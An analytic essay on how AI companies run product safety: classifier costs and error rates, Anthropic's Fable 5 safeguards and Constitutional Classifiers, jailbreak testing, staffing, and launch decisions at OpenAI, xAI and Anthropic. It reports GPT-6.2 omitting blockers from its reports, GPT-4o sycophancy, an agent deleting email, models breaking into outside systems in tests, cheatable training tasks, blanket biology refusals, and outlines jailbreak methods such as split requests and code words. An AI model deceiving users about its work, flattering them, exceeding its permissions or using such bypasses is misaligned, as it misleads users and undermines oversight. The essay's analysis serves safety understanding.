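Retraining and classifiers also incur costs at different times. Retraining takes computing power and staff time at the start, but the finished model needn't cost more to run. A classifier may be cheap to build, but the company pays to run it on every request. The Next Web (2026) reports that safety monitoring has added 20% to OpenAI's computing needs. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, an expensive round of training could easily cost less than running a classifier indefinitely. Companies mostly pay for both, because neither is reliable enough alone.

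Protections around a model are much easier to remove than changes to its weights, and companies sometimes choose them for that reason. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and gave Mythos 5, without the relevant classifiers, to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. If Anthropic had trained the dangerous skills out of the weights, the defenders would have needed a separate model. Anthropic used the same arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026).

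These protections, including Fable 5's classifiers, don't restrict an attacker who steals the weights, so defending against that threat depends on the staff who keep the weights secure. Anthropic admits that a well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. The company doesn't think such states are currently making this a priority.

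A change to the weights applies wherever the company runs the new model, while a change to one product protects only that product's users. For example, the self-harm fix is in claude.ai's system prompt. A developer who builds a counselling app on Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software use Claude, writes a separate system prompt and doesn't automatically get the fix.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in November 2026 with its new GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". It could be a serious problem for someone who asks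 for an analysis of six files and gets a confident report based on five.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. Whether a model reports honestly on its own work is a question for frontier safety research, but the quickest remedy was a product change. The same models also run in ChatGPT Work and through the API, where the Codex instructions don't apply. A company that has built its own coding tool on GPT-6.2 gets the weights with the original tendency. It can write similar instructions if it knows about the problem, but a fix that protects every customer would have to come from training. Even in Codex, the tendency is still in the weights, and the model has to keep following the instructions throughout a long task. Summer Yue's agent probably deleted her email because it had lost a similar instruction.

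### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The launch of Fable 5 also started an argument about whether customers should know when a safeguard affects them. Anthropic had added safeguards in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using Claude's answers to train another model), and the development of frontier AI. In the first three, users would see a notice that an older model was answering, but the safeguard for frontier AI development was meant to be invisible.

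It covered requests for help with building the most advanced language models, such as designing chips or the infrastructure for training. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might not take similar precautions, and its terms of service already banned people from using Claude to build competing models. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who copied the original passage onto his blog, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself rather than hand them to another model, but it would answer less effectively and without telling the user. Some press coverage wrongly described this as a secret switch to a weaker model.

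Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's list of methods: altering the prompt, using "steering vectors", which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, and a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. These methods fell somewhere between changing a product and changing the model's weights. Anthropic could apply them to selected requests without changing the model for everyone else. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

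Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, found it "shockingly hostile". Critics were especially worried about its effect on academic research. Their objection, according to Fortune (2026), was that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't.

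Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work while everyone else kept access, so that the frontier wouldn't advance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. This resolved Lambert and Ball's complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's complaint. Anthropic promised that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Under the revised rules, people using Anthropic's apps see which model has answered. On the API, the system blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead.

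Anthropic hid the safeguard so that it could launch sooner with very few false positives, according to the statement that Willison reproduces. The statement explains that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target. This reasoning is plausible. Every visible refusal gives a determined attacker some information about where the limit is, so the team has to leave a wider margin, which can catch more harmless requests from honest customers. In the revised system card, Anthropic writes that it put "robustness and coverage" first in order to launch quickly and would work on precision afterwards.

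But a hidden safeguard's mistakes are worse than a visible one's. A researcher who sees a refusal can complain, rephrase the question or use another company's model. One who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend a week building on it, or publish an incorrect measurement of Fable 5's abilities. The doubt also extends well beyond the 0.03% of traffic, because anyone who gets a poor answer to a technical question has to wonder whether a safeguard weakened it. Anthropic would also have lost reports of false positives, since customers can't report the ones they don't know about, and those reports are one of the main ways a team learns that its classifier is catching the wrong people.

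A company can disclose that a safeguard exists, and when it acts, without revealing how it detects a prohibited request. Anthropic had disclosed the existence of this safeguard from the start, although on page 13 of a 319-page document, and later began telling users when it acts. Telling users gives attackers some information, but it seems worthwhile for a restriction that legitimate researchers are likely to run into.

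Deciding whether to tell users about a safeguard is harder with spam. Anthropic's 2025 description of response steering doesn't mention telling users that Claude has received extra instructions about them. A notice would mostly help spammers, by alerting them that they had been detected. But if Claude quietly gave the charity with the newsletter worse help, the charity would have much the same complaint as the AI researchers. In its June apology, Anthropic told customers that they should have "visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". Taken literally, that would include response steering, but the company announced a change only to the safeguard on AI development.

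## How is their work measured and rewarded?

Most of the metrics that product safety teams track measure two kinds of mistake. A safeguard can let a spammer through, or it can block a charity that wants help with a newsletter. Stricter settings usually let fewer spammers through but block more charities. Teams also track what a safeguard costs to run and how quickly they repair it when it fails, whereas frontier safety researchers mostly measure the model itself.

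### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of test attacks that get a harmful result | Attacks nobody has tried; how useful the result is |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases wrongly flagged | Which users get blocked; how many flags are right |
| Added delay and computing | What a safeguard costs on every request | The harm it prevents |
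| Time to fix | Time from a report to a working repair | Flaws nobody has reported |
| Prevalence of harm | Share of real use that breaks the rules | Abuse the team can't detect |
| Capability threshold (frontier research) | Whether a model could, for example, really help to make a weapon | Whether anyone is trying |
| Rate of misaligned behaviour (frontier research) | How often a model acts against instructions in tests | Situations the tests don't resemble |

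An attack can count as a success even if the answer it extracts is poor. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions while using two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other, so an attacker who bypasses a safeguard this way gets a much worse assistant than the one Anthropic sells. The researchers were still concerned because the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model less.

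Prevalence is probably the closest of these measures to what the public cares about, but it is hard to estimate for rare harms. If one conversation in 100,000 breaks the rules, a random sample needs about ten million conversations to contain a hundred cases. Counting the cases that classifiers catch is much easier, but that count goes up whenever the team gets better at detection.

How quickly a team fixes jailbreaks matters because attackers keep finding new ones. Anthropic therefore assesses both its classifiers and its rapid response to jailbreaks in its report on the ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3 is a stricter standard for releasing models that might help someone make a weapon.

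The frontier measures can determine how strict a product safeguard must be. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), capability tests showed that Fable 5 could give malicious users significant help they couldn't find elsewhere, so the company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. But a capability test can't show how many people asking about biology want a weapon. Similarly, a low rate of misaligned behaviour is less reassuring when the tests aren't realistic enough, as with Summer Yue's small practice inbox.

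### Why 99 flags in 100 can be wrong

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people have a billion conversations with an assistant in a week and that one in 100,000 breaks the rules, which makes 10,000. A classifier catches 99% of these, or 9,900. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990,000 conversations, which adds almost exactly a million false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

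9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 999,990) ≈ 1%.

Most of the flags are wrong because rule-breaking is so rare, even though the classifier is not bad. For about half of them to be right, the team would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%.

This arithmetic largely determines how many people the team needs. If a reviewer takes two minutes to check a flag, a week's flags take about 34,000 hours, the work of about 960 people at 35 hours each. Each reviewer would check about 1,050 conversations a week and find roughly ten real cases. A company is unlikely to hire 960 people for that, and reviewers who nearly always see false alarms may start to dismiss real cases.

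The team can instead raise the threshold, which is the score above which the classifier flags a conversation. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the catch rate to 90% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. The classifier now flags about 109,000 conversations, of which 9,000 are real cases, and around 100 reviewers can check them all. But it misses 1,000 real cases instead of 100. This looks like a very good trade for spam, but it probably isn't one if each missed case could help someone make a biological weapon.

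Automatic blocking makes most of the reviewers unnecessary but interrupts about a million innocent conversations a week at the original threshold. A product manager will quickly see the effects in complaints, cancelled subscriptions and the user-satisfaction scores that companies also use to judge a new model. The 9,900 harms that the classifier may have prevented don't show up in any of these. So a product manager and a safety engineer can want different thresholds even when they accept all the same figures.

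### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

A company can also run a more careful automatic check on suspicious conversations before blocking anything. Anthropic does this in the newest published version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The original version had one classifier for the user's input and another for Claude's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In tests on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper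 on chip design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The newer version starts with a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity Claude already produces while writing an answer. The probe takes almost no extra computation, so Anthropic can run it on every exchange. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that examines the question and answer together, which helps when a user has told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The system then combines the two scores to determine whether to stop the answer. Google DeepMind also uses probes, to catch people trying to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks.

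Cunningham and colleagues also tested a rebuilt version of the older design, which allows a fairer comparison.

| | 2025 original | Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of artificial jailbreaks succeeded, down from 86% | 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts by human testers | 1 high-risk flaw in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.073% of real traffic | 0.05% of real traffic |
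| Computing | 23.7% extra | Baseline for the 2026 comparison | 3.5% of that baseline; about 1% extra on Claude Opus 4.0 |

The reduction in computing is the most convincing improvement. It also matters for safety because, according to the researchers, the first version's computing needs and refusals limited how widely Anthropic could use it.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic advertises. That figure compares the older design's 0.38% refusal rate, based on about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, with the new design's 0.05% rate over a month of real traffic. On real traffic, the older design refused 0.073%, so the new one refuses about a third less. Two intermediate designs in the same paper refused even less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but cost far more to run.

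The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thin. A high-risk flaw here means an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 such flaws in 198,000 attempts. If the new design were no better, and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak, which would work on all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours. But the result depends heavily on who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the company's bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

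It is also unclear how many of the refusals behind the 0.05% rate were right. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 500,000 refusals. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, as in the invented example, there would be only 10,000 dangerous conversations, so at most 2% of the refusals could be right. The real share could be much higher or lower, because Anthropic hasn't said how common dangerous requests are.

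### Who gets the false alarms?

Some users can face a high rate of mistaken refusals even when the average is low. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist could easily run into refusals that most customers never see.

Fable 5 is a much more extreme example. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Another company, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's general index, mostly science questions.

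Anthropic had expected this. It chose a very broad biology classifier because building a precise one first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In August, about two months after launch, Anthropic reported that the update had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could then get Fable 5's help with lab results and symptoms, though the company still blocked much professional research in fields such as virology and drug design.

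This was a reasonable choice if the alternative was launching with weak protection, but it also shows how a launch date can affect a threshold. Anthropic was able to release in June, and as a result people with innocent biology questions got worse answers for two months. The 85% figure covers only one kind of mistake. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests, but it didn't publish what share of them the old and new versions caught.

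Some customers also pay money for false alarms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company bills for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier AI development classifiers block before Claude has written anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. A biologist whose innocent question is blocked can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

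### What 161 studies found about staffing and burnout

Measures like these affect safety only if a company gives its staff the time and standing to act on them. The largest body of evidence on whether companies do this concerns "responsible AI", a broad term that covers fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions as well as safety. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do this work in companies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They searched research databases, followed citations until they found nothing new, and grouped the findings by theme. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

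More than 120 of the papers mention that companies prioritize this work below other AI development. Many describe teams as severely understaffed, partly because senior managers spend their hiring budgets on building models and products. Product teams often set the testing schedule, which leaves staff time for only a superficial check. Leaders frequently resist proposals for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Several studies link burnout to staff filling gaps outside their formal roles. Some interviewees said that colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose jobs with more resources.

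The review also found progress. Before 2023, the work often depended on individual volunteers, whereas later studies describe dedicated jobs and regular procedures. Some companies consider how well employees document model tests when judging their performance. This gives staff a reason to keep documenting them well, although other studies warn that documentation can become a formality.

These findings apply only loosely to the teams that protect Claude or ChatGPT. The corpus ends in August 2025, so it mostly predates today's frontier products, and many of the studies concern fairness testing or fields such as health care and finance. The evidence is also weaker than the number of papers suggests. People who agree to an interview about obstacles to their work will naturally describe obstacles, and engineers in most departments would probably say they need more staff. Still, the same complaints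 have come up since 2019 in many kinds of company, so they probably apply to some extent at frontier AI companies too.

Product managers describe the pressure differently from the safety staff who have to persuade them. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. The managers saw themselves more as guardrails, who uphold standards set by senior leaders, than as gatekeepers, who decide whether a product ships, as earlier research had portrayed them. They could review their own team's work or protect private data without much support, but they needed their superiors' backing to run an audit or delay a product.

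In a survey, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where there were leadership commitment and company principles. That is the largest of several estimates, and a survey can't establish that the commitment caused the practices. The finding does fit the arrangement at OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a launch. When a safety engineer loses an argument with a product manager, the reason may be the targets that an executive gave them both.

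### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

First-person accounts from inside frontier companies can partly fill the gap the review leaves. The best known from a product safety team is by Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and resigned in February 2026. He had worked on both versions of the classifiers and wrote most of the 2026 paper. In a letter to colleagues that he then published, he wrote that he had often seen people struggle to "truly let our values govern our actions". He added that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*.

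Sharma was well placed to know, and he had little obvious reason to embarrass colleagues whose work he was proud of. But he named no decision, launch or safeguard in the letter that the pressure had changed. He wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and his warning that "the world is in peril" covered a series of crises besides AI. Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, also reports concerns about global crises and organisational pressures. Anthropic had not responded to Gizmodo by publication.

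The letter is therefore decent evidence that a senior member of the safeguards staff felt pressure, but very weak evidence that Anthropic released something unsafe because of it. However, Sharma also listed among his achievements developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production", so his team evidently had enough support to get expensive protections into a paid product.

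Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that September because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, connects his resignation to the fear that AI could escape human control. That risk is mainly a subject for frontier safety research, so his resignation is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats the people who protect its current products.

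### When safety work earns money

There is also a commercial case for safety work. Companies that buy an AI system for their staff have to trust it with private data, and a supplier that prevents accidents should face fewer lawsuits. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often cited customer trust, reputation and lower legal risk to win over their leaders. Some teams became more willing to invest after a customer asked for a particular feature, such as clearer explanations of a model's decisions. These studies record which arguments staff found persuasive but don't measure how much money the work earned.

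The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after someone found a jailbreak, and the model returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A company that can lose access to a market over one jailbreak has a strong financial reason to employ people who find jailbreaks before others do.

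More precise safeguards can also bring in customers. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to its models with fewer restrictions on biology. As the company gets better at telling drug researchers from attackers, it can sell to more of the researchers. Product managers and safety staff should agree easily on this kind of work, and on making safeguards cheaper.

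Competition can push the other way. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 while competing closely, according to Huamani. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflicted. A share sale raises the cost of both a public failure and a late product, but the cost of a delay is much easier to estimate beforehand.

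Deng and colleagues also report a warning from several studies that companies that justify the work by its profitability tend to do the parts that help their image. Some adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations and didn't address the underlying harm. The commercial case is probably strongest for failures that a paying customer or a government would notice, such as stolen company data or a widely reported jailbreak. It is weaker for spam, because the people who receive it usually aren't the AI company's customers and can rarely tell which model wrote it. Regulation can give a company a reason to protect these people too, and practitioners in many of the studies cited the risk of breaking current or future laws to get funding for their work.

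## What happens when a warning meets a launch date?

Commercial pressure is easiest to judge in individual launches where staff have doubts about a product and the company must decide whether to ship it, delay it or hold part of it back. Only a handful of these decisions are well documented, and they are far from a random sample. Bad launches become public when users complain, and companies mostly disclose delays when they want credit for them or have to explain them. If a company overruled a warning and nothing visibly went wrong, outsiders would probably never hear about it. The known cases can therefore illustrate how companies make these decisions, but they can't be used to estimate how often the decisions turn out well.

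### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release.

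The problem came from how OpenAI trains its updates. It uses several reward signals to score the model's answers, some for correctness or safety and others for how much users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

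A small increase in the weight given to user approval can be enough to make training favor flattery over honesty. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

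Before release, the update generally looked fine in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly tested for harm by malicious users, and a model can flatter people who have no bad intent. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of that process.

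In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff tried the model themselves. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch the update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found this version of ChatGPT too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In its postmortem, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing didn't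 explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal trial. The difference still matters, because managers can dismiss a vague feeling more easily than a named problem that the company's own behaviour rules already discouraged. Another sign came in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

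Nobody has said publicly who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by then his product team was closely watching how many people came back each day or week. Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version than to the others. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have listened more closely to its testers.

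OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours. However, the Times reports that the restored version, from late March, was one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy even after a public failure, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

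OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and compared the second, fuller account to a good postmortem of a service outage. Without the second account, outsiders would not have learned that OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

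In the longer postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI clearly kept the promise about tests. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new default model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B figures are more persuasive because a model trained against a sycophancy score tends to do well on a test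 that uses a similar score.

Outside evidence supports this. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI also created new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance.

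It is much less clear that OpenAI would stop a launch over a bad result. None of these documents describes a release that the company held back because of the model's personality or honesty. The GPT-5 system card shows that a measurable decline doesn't automatically block a release. The new default model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests involving hateful threats and sexual exploitation. OpenAI judged the sexual exploitation failures low severity, said it would work on both problems, and released the model.

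The GPT-6.2 models are a better test of the promise, because deception was on the 2025 list. OpenAI knew about their "blocker deception" when it released them, and relied on the Codex instructions to reduce it. The release didn't break the promise, which was only to consider such problems as reasons to block a launch. But it suggests that a moderate behaviour problem will usually lead to a product fix rather than a delay.

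The pressure that led to the GPT-4o launch has continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had just announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and customers could now choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. Giving people that choice is reasonable, but daily use was one of the measures on which the sycophantic update had done well.

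### Grok and the checks that didn't hold

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a change reached users without passing the required check. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. xAI admitted that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)).

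In this case there may have been no warning to ignore, because the people who could have given one never saw the change. xAI should have known by May that an employee could skip its review, since it had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for a similar incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). This time the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the chatbot around the clock, as Gonzales reports in eWeek.

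Less than two months later, Grok failed again. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the holiday weekend xAI had told the chatbot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Late on 7 July, the company updated other code that fed into Grok. By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

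xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The faulty instructions included telling it to reflect the tone and context of a post, according to Dataconomy. Under such an instruction, a chatbot replying to an extremist will tend to sound like one. A tester who showed Grok a few dozen hateful posts would probably have found the problem within an hour, but it is unclear whether anybody tried this or raised a concern.

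The May reforms seem to have helped outsiders more than they helped xAI. The company had published its prompts, so reporters could see the instruction about politically incorrect claims. But xAI traced the failure to code elsewhere in the system, and a stricter review of the prompt alone might not catch a problem there. The new checks either didn't cover this code or let the change through.

xAI froze Grok's account on X on the Tuesday and restored it on the Saturday, after removing the code. It also launched Grok 4, the next version, within days of the posts. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative. If the head of a company edits the prompt himself, a reviewer has to be unusually brave to reject the edit.

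### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made the opposite choice in April 2026, when it withheld a finished model from most of its customers. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. One flaw it found, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic writes in the model's system card that early signs in training worried it enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model widely. Staff began using it on 24 February, and what they found in testing led Anthropic to restrict its release.

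On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) commits up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

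In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its assessment under that policy had found that catastrophic risks remained low. Executives therefore restricted the model because of a risk that their main safety rules didn't require them to act on. This is to their credit, but the same rules wouldn't have stopped them from deciding otherwise. The system card doesn't name the people who made the decision.

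Some observers doubted that the restriction was much of a sacrifice. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and notes that the public got a version of Mythos with guardrails only two months later. The doubts have some merit, since the partners included some of the world's largest technology companies and Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because they don't know what a general release would have earned.

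Bruce Schneier and David Lie make a more careful criticism in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They call the restriction "evidence of seriousness" but complain that the public can't check the reasons for it. For example, Anthropic reported that human experts agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but did not report how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. The security company Aisle had also reproduced many of the published findings with smaller public models. Schneier and Lie also object to one private company deciding whose systems get protected first.

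The restriction could have been both good marketing and the right decision. Evidence since April suggests that the danger was real. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is Anthropic's own count, but the partners had to deal with the flaws and would have had little reason to put up with thousands of worthless reports.

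In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations and wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of these cyber skills. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that still withheld the dangerous skills. By October Anthropic had set up three tiers of access for security professionals. The original restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months and Anthropic time to build the classifiers.

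### The engineers Anthropic took off product work

Anthropic made a less visible sacrifice in early April, when it put hardening its own systems ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. The security team directed this company-wide effort after concluding that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was a tempting target for well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing controls hadn't been built for.

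According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The company also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

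Of these cases, this is the clearest example of security staff changing what product teams did. Normally, a security engineer who asks a product team to fix a flaw may have to wait while the team finishes a feature, but here the teams delayed features to do the security work first. The exit criteria were also sensible, because without them managers could have declared the emergency over as soon as a product fell behind schedule.

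There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic published them on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so it had a strong interest in showing how much it had already done. It didn't say how many product engineers it employs, so the 150 could be most of them or a modest share. The company also continued to release models during this period, including Fable 5, so it slowed its features more than its models.

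Anthropic admits that the effort also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the summer's break-ins happened. In the spring, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks a model could cheat on. But it later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

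### Astra

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 is the only one of these cases where a rule written in advance clearly applied. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical capability in Astra, and it told the public the next day.

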